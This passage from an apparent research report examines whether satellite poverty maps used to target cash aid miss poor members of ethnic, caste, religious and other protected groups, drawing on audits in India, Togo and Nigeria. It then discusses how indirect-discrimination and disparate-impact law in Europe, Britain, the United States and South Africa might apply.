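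In South Africa, mismatches between built-up area and the official urban label can also follow racial lines. Under apartheid, the government forced large numbers of Black people into the reserves, by then called "homelands". Some of the settlements this created were as crowded as townships but had few jobs and were officially rural. A satellite model that links buildings with wealth could overestimate how well off these settlements are, and a check based on the official label would count the error as rural.

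Nobody can use recent census data to tabulate urbanisation by ethnicity or religion in Nigeria, one of the ten countries in the study by Aiken and colleagues. The government left both questions out of the 1991 and 2006 censuses because the answers affect the balance of political power. Researchers have to use household surveys instead, which cover far fewer people.

Kenya's census does ask about both, and its Muslims, about a tenth of the population in 2019, are one group for which a national average would be misleading. Many live in Mombasa, the country's second city, and in other old trading ports on the coast, while many others are Somali herders in the dry and thinly settled north-east. Their overall urban share could be close to the national average even though errors of either kind would affect a large part of the community. These errors would not cancel out, because a herding family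 in Mandera gains nothing from aid that goes to Mombasa by mistake.

### Indigenous peoples in Latin America

About half of Indigenous people in Latin America now live in towns and cities, compared with roughly four-fifths of the region's whole population. El Alto in Bolivia, a city of close to a million people, is largely Aymara.

Spanish colonists and later landowners took over much of the best farmland, which left many Indigenous communities in highlands and forests or on estates where they owed labour. Poverty, land shortages and, in Peru and Guatemala, civil war have since driven many people to cities, where they have often settled on the outskirts.

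In Colombia's 2005 census, nearly four-fifths of Indigenous people lived outside towns, compared with about a quarter of the whole population. More than seven-tenths of Afro-Colombians lived in towns, close to the national share. On residence alone, the shift of aid away from rural places in Colombia's simulated programme would be expected to affect Indigenous people far more than Afro-Colombians. But the national average is a poor guide to where Afro-Colombians live, since many live in villages along the rivers of the Pacific coast.

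### Sri Lanka's plantation Tamils

Satellite images can show more about a place's residents than whether they live in an urban area. In the nineteenth century, British planters in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, recruited Tamil labourers from southern India to grow coffee and later tea. They housed the labourers on the estates in "line rooms", long barracks divided into small dwellings, and many of the labourers' descendants still live there. These Tamils, listed in the census as Indian Tamils, are distinct from the Sri Lankan Tamils of the north and east, whose ancestors arrived many centuries earlier. A law passed soon after independence in 1948 left most of the plantation Tamils without citizenship, and Sri Lanka did not fully resolve their status until 2003.

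Indian Tamils made up about 4% of Sri Lanka's population in the 2012 census. A similar share of the population lived in the "estate sector", which official statistics treat as a third category alongside urban and rural. The two groups overlap heavily, but some Indian Tamils live in towns and some estate residents belong to other groups.

Sri Lankan tea estates have closely planted slopes, winding tracks and rows of long roofs, whereas a typical village has houses scattered among gardens and rice fields. Engstrom and colleagues' model of Sri Lankan poverty used types of farmland and roof materials as features. Even without data on ethnicity, a model could therefore learn to recognise places where plantation Tamils live. A binary urban-rural label would not reveal this, because both estates and villages are classed as rural.

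Whether this would help or hurt plantation Tamils depends on what the model learns about estates, which are much poorer than the rest of the country. In the official household survey of 2019, about a third of estate residents were poor, compared with 15% of rural residents and 6% of urban ones. If the training data include enough estates, a model that recognises them could correctly rank them as poor and direct aid to them. If the data include only a few, the model might mistake the long rows of roofs for a prosperous small town, or give estates the average wealth of rural Sri Lanka. Either mistake would overestimate their wealth.

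### Age, sex and disability

Age correlates with urbanisation in nearly every country, but the pattern depends on birth rates and on who moves. In rural England, 27% of residents are 65 or over, compared with roughly 17% in urban areas, according to *Key findings, Statistical Digest of Rural England*. The British government's *Population* (2026) gives the rural figure as nearly 2.6 million of 9.7 million residents. More people in England tend to move into mainly rural districts than out of them, except at ages 15 to 19, when more tend to leave. The gap is smaller in the United States, where about a fifth of people outside metropolitan areas are 65 or over, compared with about a sixth in metropolitan areas.

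In India's 2011 census, 8.8% of rural residents and 8.1% of urban residents were 60 or over, a very small difference. In poorer countries, children are often the more important age group. Rural families in much of Africa have more children than urban ones, and many young adults move to the city, so the countryside has larger shares of both children and old people. A map that made African villages look too rich would therefore tend to disadvantage both groups.

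Sex correlates with urbanisation much less, as the Indian figures show, mainly because most men and women live in the same households. Migration produces modest differences. More men than women have moved to Indian cities for work, while in much of Latin America women outnumber men in cities, partly because many moved there for domestic work. Even so, a programme that picks whole places can hardly select many more men than women. Unequal treatment by sex is more likely to arise later, for instance if the programme pays the head of the household.

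Countries publish different figures for disability in rural and urban areas, and they measure disability differently. India's 2011 census counted 26.8 million disabled people, 18.6 million in rural areas and 8.1 million in urban areas, according to the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment's *Handbook on Social Welfare Statistics, 2018* (2018). That is about 2.2% of the rural population and 2.1% of the urban population. These rates are so far below the World Health Organization's global estimate of 16% that the census must have missed most people with milder impairments, which could hide a real difference between rural and urban rates. The American Community Survey, which asks about difficulties with everyday activities, found a disability rate of about 15% in rural areas and 13% in urban areas in 2021. Some of that gap exists because the rural population is older.

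### Segregation inside cities and in the countryside

Two groups can have the same urban share but live in different parts of the city. Indiastat's *Specimen Data Tables* list 65.5 million people living in slums in the 2011 Indian census, of whom 13.4 million belonged to Scheduled Castes. Among urban residents, 28% of people from Scheduled Castes lived in a slum, compared with 16% of everyone else.

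Shrinkage towards the mean could therefore disadvantage the Scheduled Castes in villages, where most of them live, and reliance on built-up area could disadvantage them in slums. Comparing urban with rural results could miss both errors, because neither necessarily changes the average for all urban or all rural places.

Chandramouli's *Census of India 2011* reports that 15.2% of rural Scheduled Tribe households had a television, compared with 33.4% of all rural households. The Scheduled Tribes are more rural than other Indians and, by this measure at least, also poorer than other villagers. Shrinkage would therefore probably raise the estimates for their villages more than for the average village.

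Segregation in American cities has well-documented causes, including discriminatory lending and "redlining", the practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. The American areas in the ten-country study are too large to show most of the effects of segregation. They average about 140,000 people, so one area can contain both a poor Black neighbourhood and a rich white one.

### From areas to individuals

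Ethnic data often come as shares for districts or counties. It is tempting to compare these with how urban each district is and conclude that members of a group live in towns, but that does not follow. Take three invented districts with 100 people each:

| | Urban residents | Minority residents | Minority residents in urban areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| District B | 40 | 20 | 0 |
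| District C | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Across districts, the correlation between urban share and minority share is 1. Across the 300 individuals, the correlation between living in an urban area and belonging to the minority is negative (−0.41), because every member of the minority lives in the countryside. An aid agency with only the district figures would expect an error that disadvantages rural places to leave the minority unaffected, but it would affect every member.

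The sociologist W. S. Robinson described this problem, now called the ecological fallacy, in 1950 with data from the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had lower illiteracy rates, with a correlation of −0.53. Among individuals the correlation was 0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. They tended to settle in states where people born in the United States were more literate.

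American data on race and place can mislead in a similar way. More than nine in ten minority Americans live in metropolitan areas, but the Center on Rural Innovation reports that 86 of the 100 most marginalised counties are rural, and that 60 of those 86 are on Tribal lands or in Southern regions with large Black populations. Data from these counties alone could wrongly suggest that most minority Americans live in the countryside.

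Prisons also distort the recorded racial make-up of rural areas, because the census counts prisoners where they are held. In the Northeast, 39% of the rural Black population is incarcerated. Forest County in Pennsylvania had 1,555 Black residents in 2020, or 22% of its population, and nearly all of them were inmates in its state prison. If a satellite map led to more aid for the county's households, someone judging by its racial make-up would conclude that many Black people had benefited, when almost none would have received anything.

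Household surveys avoid this problem when they record each respondent's religion or ethnicity, as many DHS surveys do. Researchers can then count how many members of a group live in places that a map ranks wrongly, without using the urban label as a stand-in. Small groups are still difficult to study this way, because a survey of 20,000 households would include only about 200 from a minority that makes up 1% of the population. Members of such a group often live close together, so those households might come from only a few clusters.

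## What audits show about errors between groups

The earlier formula for the gap between two groups also works for the share of each group's poor members that a programme reaches. Suppose the programme reaches a fraction $q_r$ of poor people in rural places and $q_u$ of equally poor people in urban places. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the shares of each group's poor members who live in rural places, the gap between groups A and B is

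$$(r_A-r_B)(q_r-q_u)$$

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 members each, all equally poor. Group A is 80% rural and group B is 40% rural. The programme reaches 60% of the poor in rural places but only 30% in urban ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor members in rural places | 80 | 40 |
| Reached in rural places (60%) | 48 | 24 |
| Poor members in urban places | 20 | 60 |
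| Reached in urban places (30%) | 6 | 18 |
| Reached in total | 54 | 42 |

The two groups' rural shares differ by 40 percentage points, and rural and urban selection rates differ by 30, so the gap between the groups is 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 points. If group and residence were less correlated, with A 62% rural and B 58%, the gap would be only 1.2 points.

The more urban group loses in this example, but group A would lose if the two selection rates were swapped. In the simulated American programme described earlier, the map moved aid from urban to rural areas. If where people live were the only factor, racial minorities would lose slightly from that, because they are more likely than white Americans to live in urban areas.

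The formula needs the rural share of each group's poor members, which may be well above the share for the whole group. If the programme also treats the groups differently within each kind of place, the gap has two more terms:

$$(r_A-r_B)(\bar q_r-\bar q_u)+\bar r\,d_r+(1-\bar r)\,d_u$$

Here $d_r$ is the rate at which the programme reaches A's rural poor minus the rate for B's, $d_u$ is the same difference in urban places, and a bar marks the average of the two groups' figures. If the programme reached only 40% of A's rural poor but still 60% of B's, A's total would fall to 38%, below B's 42%. Residence would still raise A's total by 8 points relative to B's, but unequal treatment within villages would lower it by 12.

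Census tables can supply the rural shares, but only an audit that knows which group people belong to can measure $d_r$ and $d_u$.

### Tribal and caste villages in India

Kondmann and Zhu (2021), in *Under the Radar*, tested whether errors in satellite estimates vary with the share of a village's residents who belong to Scheduled Tribes or Scheduled Castes. They left out cities, so their audit cannot show whether differences in error between urban and rural areas harm either group.

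They used data on 525,255 villages, nearly all the villages in India. Their models estimated each village's poverty rate from its coordinates and its average brightness at night. They used either a linear regression or a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. They trained the models on 20 states and territories and tested them on the other 16, where the regression had an R² of 0.19 for poverty and the random forest had 0.32. They also estimated whether every household in a village had electricity for all purposes.

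One audit tested for bias by matching each village with an above-median share of Scheduled Tribe residents to the most similar village below the median, based on location, population, poverty and electrification. It then compared the models' errors in the two sets of villages, and did the same for Scheduled Castes. Since matched villages are about equally poor, any consistent difference in predicted poverty must come from something else, such as how brightly lit they are.

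The table shows how predictions for the villages of interest differed from those for their matches, in percentage points.

| | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Tribes, poverty | +1.09 | +1.21 |
| Scheduled Tribes, electrification | −1.27 | −0.90 |
| Scheduled Castes, poverty | −0.30 | −0.40 |
| Scheduled Castes, electrification | +0.27 | +0.14 |

The models predicted more poverty in Scheduled Tribe villages than in equally poor villages elsewhere, and slightly less in Scheduled Caste villages. Aid based on these predictions would tend to favor Scheduled Tribe villages and disadvantage Scheduled Caste villages.

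Kondmann and Zhu suggest that governments may have invested less in infrastructure in tribal villages, leaving them darker than their living standards would imply. Members of Scheduled Castes are spread more evenly across villages, often in populous areas where light from richer neighbours spills over. The researchers could not establish whether public spending, culture or something else caused the differences.

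All of the differences are statistically significant but small. If poverty rates vary as much in the test states as they do nationally, the random forest's typical error is about 18 points, roughly fifteen times the largest difference in poverty. The significance tests probably overstate the precision, because nearby villages resemble each other and one village could be matched to several others.

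The study splits villages at the median population share for each group, which may hide larger effects. More than half of Indian villages have no Scheduled Tribe residents, so the median is zero and a village with a handful of tribal families counts as tribal. For Scheduled Castes, the median is 12%. Comparing almost entirely tribal villages with villages that have no tribal residents might well give a larger difference.

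Matching villages on poverty also removes the effect of shrinkage towards the mean from the comparison. With an R² of 0.32, shrinkage would make a village whose poverty rate is 20 points above average look roughly 14 points less poor than it is. The extra 1.2 points of poverty predicted for tribal villages would offset less than a tenth of that. The audit does not count the remaining error as bias, because equally poor villages without tribal residents have nearly the same error. But if tribal villages are poorer than most, their residents could still lose aid to richer villages.

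### Ethnic and religious groups in Togo

The rural expansion of Togo's Novissi programme used the satellite map only to help identify the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, and used the phone model to select who was paid within them. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) compared how several targeting methods treated different groups. Its reassuring results are for the phone model, not the satellite map.

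They simulated a nationwide programme for the poorest 29% of households, because the survey of the rural programme had not recorded all the traits they needed. Their data came from a 2018–2019 household survey that included the household head's sex, ethnicity, religion, age, marital status, disability and number of children. For each group, they subtracted the share that was truly among the poorest 29% from the share that a method selected. If $FP$ is the number of members selected by mistake, $FN$ the number of poor members missed and $N$ the size of the group, the result is

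$$\frac{FP-FN}{N}$$

A positive result means that a method selects too many members of the group, and a negative one means that it selects too few.

The phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and it did not significantly exclude particular ethnic groups, religions or age groups, though its accuracy differed slightly between groups. GiveDirectly, the charity that worked with the government on the rural programme, published a summary by Marchenko under a heading saying that the AI targeting "did not discriminate against vulnerable groups". Readers could easily take that heading to mean that the satellite step had passed the same test.

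Geographic targeting produced the largest differences between groups of all the methods tested. This was true both when the simulations used the satellite map of cantons and when they used a survey-based map of the country's 40 prefectures, which are larger, so the satellite images may not be the cause. Any method that selects everyone in a district will include too many members of a group concentrated in poor districts and miss the poor members of groups that live elsewhere.

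Equal selection rates do not guarantee equal accuracy. If a programme misses ten poor members of a group and selects ten better-off members instead, the group's selection rate does not change. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Inness, 2020), an essay on models that use aerial images, describes a stricter standard called equalized odds. It requires each type of error to be equally common in every group, so a programme would have to miss the same share of poor people in each.

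The comparison also leaves out people without phones, because it covers only the 4,171 of 6,171 surveyed households that the researchers could match to phone records. Households that gave a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 a day, and those that did not consumed $1.75. In rural areas, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone. A programme that pays by phone can therefore miss many more women than men, even though the phone model may treat male and female subscribers alike.

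### Language groups in Nigeria

The most direct evidence on a satellite-based map comes from Nigeria. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) examines a map that the Nigerian government used to direct emergency payments to the urban poor. The map combined satellite images with other data, including mobile connectivity, so the results do not isolate the effect of the images.

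Their group comparison used a simulated nationwide programme that gave aid to every household in the poorest wards, the smallest administrative units, until it had covered 10% of the population. They chose the wards in three ways:

- from the satellite-based map
- from a 2018 DHS survey, with estimates filled in for wards that it had not visited
- from the separate 2018–2019 living standards survey that they also used to judge the results, which shows how well ward-level targeting could do with near-perfect information

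They then grouped households by the head's sex, age, religion and language, and compared each group's share of the selected households with its share of poor households. They used language as a proxy for ethnicity, which the survey had not recorded.

Even with near-perfect information, the programme selected too many Hausa speakers (40% of Nigerians) and too few Igbo speakers (11%). All three methods also selected too few households headed by women.

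Aid can miss the poor people in one group even when the poverty map is accurate. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in a Hausa-speaking ward are poor, as are 40 of the 100 people in an Igbo-speaking ward. A programme that can afford to help only one ward correctly picks the Hausa-speaking one. The 40 poor Igbo speakers, a third of all the poor people in the two wards, then get nothing. Something similar probably happens on a large scale in Nigeria, because most Hausa speakers live in the poorer north and most Igbo speakers live in the richer, more densely settled south-east.

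Selecting smaller areas does not reliably reduce disparities between groups. Selecting wards instead of local government areas, which contain about eleven wards on average, slightly reduced the disparities between religions but increased those between age groups. Neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance.

The satellite-based map led to disparities similar in size and direction to those from the DHS survey. Smythe and Blumenstock conclude that machine learning did not make the programme less fair overall. That is reasonable for large differences, but the test could have missed smaller ones because it used only the 464 wards covered by both surveys. A programme covering 10% of the population would select about 46 of them. If Igbo speakers lived in about a ninth of those 46, the result for them would depend on roughly five wards.

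The map and the DHS method may also share some errors, because the map's developers trained it on DHS data. All three methods ranked wards by an index of possessions, so comparing them cannot show whether the index undercounts the poor in the more urban groups.

### Whether images reveal who lives in a place

A model can only treat a group's neighbourhoods differently from equally poor ones nearby if something in its data sets them apart. *Demographics-Informed Neural Network for Multi-Modal Spatiotemporal forecasting of Urban Growth* (2025) reports a model that explained 80% of the variation in demographic data, which at first appears to suggest that satellite images reveal a great deal about residents.

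Much of that score comes from estimating total population. R² was 0.935 for total population and 0.934 for the numbers of men and women. About half the people in nearly every neighbourhood are women, so a model that can estimate total population can estimate the number of women without detecting anything about sex. Similarly, a model could predict the number of Black residents fairly well just by finding densely populated areas. A better test would be to predict each group's share of the population, preferably among neighbourhoods that are equally dense and poor.

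The paper also cites research showing that Black Americans often live in segregated, physically distinct neighbourhoods and suggests that satellite images should make these easier to identify. This is plausible, but the paper infers it from housing patterns and does not test it.

*Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (2026) examined how well general-purpose satellite features predict the characteristics of urban neighbourhoods. The features worked best for characteristics closely tied to buildings and the shape of the land, and results varied from city to city. Images are therefore more likely to reveal a group if it lives in a distinctive kind of housing, as Sri Lanka's plantation Tamils do.

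As with the tea estates, a model that recognises a group could help or harm it, depending on the training data. But a model can treat groups differently even without detailed images. Kondmann and Zhu found differences using only the coordinates and brightness of each village.

### Why there are so few direct tests

The studies of India, Togo and Nigeria are the main direct tests of how geographic poverty estimates treat protected groups, and none isolates the effect of built-up area in daytime images. Aiken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no one had systematically studied fairness in satellite poverty mapping. They blamed this partly on the shortage of good data in the countries where the maps are most useful. Their own ten-country study compared urban and rural places but not protected groups.

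Poverty surveys often do not record the trait in question, such as ethnicity in Nigeria. Governments and survey teams may avoid asking because the answers are politically sensitive or could put people at risk.

When data on race are missing, American researchers often estimate a person's race from their surname and address. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) point out that the census surname table used for this method omits about 10% of the population, for whom the estimates are much worse. They improved the estimates, especially for Hispanic and Asian voters, with a language model that can handle unfamiliar names. But the method still needs reliable data on names and race, which few of the countries that use satellite poverty maps are likely to have.

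Inferring race from addresses can also distort an audit of a map. If a minority family lives in a mostly white area, the method may classify the family as white, and the audit then counts any error in the map's estimate for that area as an error affecting white people.

Data on groups may also be available only for areas too large to show the problem. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a study of a model that predicts where people will go next, is an example. It counted a prediction as correct if the true destination was among the model's top 20 guesses, and estimated the accuracy for a typical member of each group.

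| | Small postal areas | Counties |
|---|---|---|
| White | 39.0% | 38.3% |
| Hispanic | 35.5% | 35.9% |
| Asian | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| Black | 33.5% | 35.1% |

For the same model, the gap between white and Black users was 5.5 percentage points with data for small areas but 3.2 points with county data. County averages mix neighbourhoods where the model does well with ones where it does badly. Comparing poverty maps with district-level data on ethnicity would have the same problem.

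An audit can also test the wrong groups. Inness notes that a test of equalized odds requires the researcher to know in advance which groups might be at risk. *Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026), a study of models trained on government data, found that checking one trait at a time can make a system look fair when people with a particular combination of race and religion are at a disadvantage. But testing combinations worsens the problem of small samples, because two unrelated traits that each apply to 10% of households occur together in only 1%.

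### Comparing maps with existing methods

No aid programme has perfect information about who is poor, so defenders of satellite maps can argue that the maps should be compared with the method a government would otherwise use. A map that misses many poor people in a minority group may still be an improvement if that method would miss more of them.

Evidence from Nigeria supports this argument well. Smythe and Blumenstock estimated that a programme reaching 7.3 million people would include 6.75 million poor people if it chose wards using the satellite-based map, compared with 5.79 million if it used the DHS survey. They detected no increase in disparities between groups. The map's advantage depends on choosing small areas, because the DHS visited only 14% of wards. The survey did better for a programme that selected whole states.

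The evidence from Togo is more mixed. The table shows what share of the poorest 29% each method reached in the study by Aiken, Bellue and colleagues.

| | Within the 100 poorest cantons | Nationwide simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |
| Informal workers (the programme's original rule) | 22% | 24% |
| Satellite map of cantons | 33% | 48% |
| Survey map of prefectures | 39% | 45% |
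| Phone model | 47% | 50% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 63% |

Nationwide, the satellite map did slightly better than the survey map and much better than the programme's original rule, which was designed to help workers affected by lockdowns in the capital. Within the 100 poorest cantons, the satellite map was hardly better than choosing at random. The survey map had an unfair advantage in that test because the measure of poverty partly depended on which prefecture people lived in.

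The proxy means test, which estimates a household's consumption from characteristics such as its housing and possessions, was the most accurate. Togo could not use it because the country had no register with the necessary information on every household. The simulation also probably overstates the test's accuracy, since the formula came from the same survey that the researchers used to judge it, and such formulas become less accurate as they age.

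Newer data may be a poor replacement for a proxy means test where one is available. Pritadrajati cites a study in Bangladesh in which phone-based targeting, though cheaper, found 32% of the poorest households, compared with 52% for a proxy means test. Pritadrajati also warns that average accuracy can improve while a programme keeps missing the same households.

A new poverty map can reach more poor people overall but fewer in one group. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of poor people and an old method reaches 40% of the poor in each. A new map reaches 60% in one group and 35% in the other. The overall share reached rises from 40% to 47.5%, but the second group is worse off. A comparison of average accuracy would favour the new map and not show this loss. To find out whether a group loses from the change, an auditor has to count how many of its poor members each method misses, using the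 same survey for both.

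## When unequal outcomes count as indirect discrimination

A satellite poverty map can miss more of one group's poor members than another's without anyone breaking the law. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as refusing aid to a family because it is Muslim. A programme that helps the places a map ranks poorest does not discriminate directly, because its rule mentions no group. It could still discriminate indirectly, depending on whom the rule disadvantages and whether the people running the programme can justify using it.

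### The test in Europe and Britain

The EU's Race Equality Directive (Council of the European Union, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC*, 2000) covers discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in employment, social protection, education, and goods and services offered to the public. Britain applies a similar test to more characteristics under section 19 of the *Equality Act 2010*.

The test first requires a rule that applies to everyone. Both laws call this a "provision, criterion or practice", a phrase broad enough to cover a cut-off on a map and probably the decision to use the map.

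The rule must then affect a legally protected group. LAG's *Introduction and statutory machinery* lists the characteristics protected in Britain as age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. Not all of them are protected in every setting. In public services, for example, the ban on age discrimination protects only adults, so it would not help rural children.

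The rule must also put the group at a "particular disadvantage" compared with other people. Neither law sets a numerical threshold. The claimant does not have to show that anyone intended the disadvantage or explain why it occurs. The UK Supreme Court settled that last point in *Essop v Home Office* (2017). Ethnic minority and older civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than others, and nobody could identify why. Someone challenging a map could therefore rely on its unequal results without proving that the model had given too much weight to buildings.

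Even then, the rule is lawful if the decision-maker can justify it. Under the Directive, the rule must have a legitimate aim, and the means of achieving it must be "appropriate and necessary". British law requires a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and courts interpret this test in much the same way. A map is appropriate if it helps to find poor people, and necessary if no other reasonable method would do so with less harm to the group. The court also weighs the harm against the benefit.

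The claimant first has to produce enough evidence to suggest discrimination. The burden of proof then shifts to the decision-maker, who has to justify the rule.

### Choosing whom to compare

The result can depend on which people the court compares. Suppose a cash programme reaches only poor people, and two groups are affected as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All members | 2,000 | 5,000 |
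| Poor members | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Poor members who receive aid | 400 | 600 |
| Share of all members who receive aid | 20% | 12% |
| Share of poor members who receive aid | 40% | 60% |

Group A does better if the court compares all members of each group, and worse if it compares only the poor members. British law requires that there be no material difference between the circumstances of the people compared, which favours comparing only poor people when a programme is meant for them. A claimant therefore needs data on both poverty and ethnicity, not just a count of recipients by ethnic group.

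### Disparate impact in the United States

The American legal term for indirect discrimination is disparate impact. The concept goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not require diplomas and test scores that disproportionately excluded Black workers and were unrelated to the job.

In US housing cases, the federal housing department used a three-step test (HUD, 2023). The plaintiff first shows that a policy has an unequal effect, and the defendant then shows that the policy is necessary for a legitimate interest. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory policy would serve that interest. In Europe, the defendant has to show that there was no suitable alternative, so American plaintiffs have the harder task.

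President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so the status of disparate-impact liability in December 2026 varies by law.

| | What it covers | Supreme Court's position | Federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including mortgages | Allows disparate-impact claims (2015) | HUD has proposed removing its rule |
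| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All lending | Has not decided | Regulator stopped recognising such claims in July 2026 |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Programmes that receive federal money | The statute bans only intentional discrimination (2001) | Several departments have removed disparate impact |

Title VI matters most for public benefits. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules on 10 December 2025. The Department of Commerce (2026) followed in April 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) in June, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Education (2026) in July. Individuals have been unable to sue under these rules since 2001, so enforcement was left to the departments. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

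For lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the statute does not authorise disparate-impact claims, because its text has no language about effects. But the CFPB quotes a 1976 Senate report in which the committee expected courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Courts do not have to agree, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

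The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the new rule on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

HUD (2026) proposed in January to remove its own rule and let the courts interpret the Fair Housing Act. In August, HUD also proposed to drop disparate impact from its Title VI rules and took comments until 9 October. Neither change would undo the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling.

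State law can go further than federal law. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

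The Department of Justice makes the same objection to disparate-impact liability in general, arguing that organisations afraid of being sued will balance their results by race, which the Constitution forbids. The objection has some merit when a quota is the easiest remedy, but it is weaker for a poverty map, because an agency can often reduce the disparity by collecting better data on the places where the map is inaccurate, without classifying anyone by race.

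### Pretoria's electricity and water charges

In *City Council of Pretoria v Walker* (1998), South Africa's Constitutional Court considered whether treating areas differently can discriminate against the people who live there. Pretoria had recently merged with two Black townships, Atteridgeville and Mamelodi. The council charged households in the old, mostly white part of the city for their metered electricity and water. Most township homes had no meters, so the council charged households there a flat rate, which was lower than the average metered bill. Council officials also took legal action over unpaid bills only in old Pretoria.

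Walker, a white resident of old Pretoria, withheld part of his payments, and the council sued him. The council argued that it had distinguished between areas, not races.

The majority rejected that argument. Apartheid law had restricted where people of each race could live, so in Pretoria a distinction by area was also a distinction by race. The judges held that this was indirect racial discrimination even though the council had not intended it.

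South Africa's constitution prohibits only unfair discrimination, so the court then considered whether each practice was unfair. It found that the flat rate and the resulting subsidy from old Pretoria were fair, because the arrangement was temporary while the council installed meters. It found that suing only residents of old Pretoria was unfair. Walker still had to pay his bill, because the court held that withholding payment was not the right remedy.

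Justice Albie Sachs disagreed that there had been indirect discrimination. In his view, the council had responded to real differences between the areas, such as whether homes had meters. A government defending a poverty map would probably make a similar argument, which would be stronger where race and location are only weakly correlated.

### Electricity meters in a Roma district

The EU's leading case is *CHEZ*, which the Court of Justice decided in July 2015. CHEZ, an electricity company in Bulgaria, had put the meters in one mostly Roma district of the town of Dupnitsa on concrete posts, six to seven metres above the ground. Elsewhere it put them at about 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. The company said the height prevented tampering and illegal connections.

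Anelia Nikolova, who brought the complaint, ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. The court held that the ban on ethnic discrimination also protects people outside the ethnic group who suffer the same disadvantage from a measure that affects a whole district. A similar rule has been in Britain's Equality Act since January 2024.

The court did not decide whether CHEZ had broken the law. It left that to the Bulgarian court, but explained how to decide:

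- If the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents, it was direct discrimination.
- If not, the practice was in principle capable of being indirect discrimination. The company could justify it by the need to protect the network and record consumption, but only if no less restrictive method would work and the harm to residents was not excessive.

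The court also held that a measure causes a "particular disadvantage" if it particularly disadvantages people of a given ethnic origin, even if the disadvantage is not especially serious. It regarded CHEZ's failure to produce evidence of tampering as relevant, since the company had claimed that the problem was common knowledge.

The same poverty map could raise questions of both indirect and direct discrimination. If an agency used the map without knowing that it underestimated poverty in Roma districts, the case would concern indirect discrimination. If the agency learned of the error and left it uncorrected because the residents were Roma, that would be direct discrimination, which cannot be justified under the Directive in the way indirect discrimination can.

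### Whether the law protects rural residents as such

Place of residence is not a protected characteristic under the Race Equality Directive or the Equality Act. A villager who misses out because a map favours cities therefore has to link the error to a protected characteristic.

International human rights law goes further. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights requires the states that have joined it to guarantee its rights, including social security and an adequate standard of living, without discrimination on a list of grounds that ends with "other status". In its General Comment 20 (2009), the UN committee that monitors the treaty interpreted those words to mean that a person's rights should not depend on where they live, for example on whether they live in an urban or a rural area, or in a formal or an informal settlement.

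General Comment 20 does not prohibit geographic targeting. The committee accepts differences in treatment that have a legitimate aim and are proportionate to it. A state can cite a lack of money as justification only if it has made every effort to use the resources it has. The comment is an authoritative interpretation of the Covenant but is not legally binding. Individuals can complain to the committee only about states that have accepted an additional protocol. Most states have not accepted it, and the United States has never ratified the Covenant itself.

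The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Carson v United Kingdom* (2010) that place of residence can be a protected status. The claimants, British pensioners living abroad whose state pensions did not rise with inflation, still lost because the court did not consider their situation comparable to that of pensioners in Britain. Claimants therefore have to show a comparable situation as well as a protected status.

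Unlike most countries, France prohibits discrimination based on place of residence. It added this ground in 2014, mainly because employers were rejecting applicants from poor suburbs. French law also allows measures that favour residents of certain areas to promote equal treatment. Geographic targeting in itself would therefore probably be lawful there, but a map that wrongly left out poor areas could be challenged.

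### A government cash transfer

Suppose a government gives cash to households in the districts that a satellite map ranks poorest, and the map tends to miss districts where an ethnic minority lives. A poor member of that minority in an excluded district would have the clearest complaint. Under the reasoning in *CHEZ*, a neighbour from the majority could complain too. In many European countries, a public equality body could also investigate.

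The law that applies depends on the country. Nigeria's constitution prohibits laws and government actions that put people at a disadvantage because of their ethnic group, place of origin, sex or religion, and it covers how a law works in practice as well as its wording. Nigerians and Togolese can also take human rights complaints to the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, without first going through their national courts. Nigerian or ECOWAS judges would not necessarily treat an error in a map as indirect discrimination.

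The claimant would need three kinds of evidence:

- how the programme chose districts, including the map and the cut-off
- which groups live in the districts that the programme included and excluded
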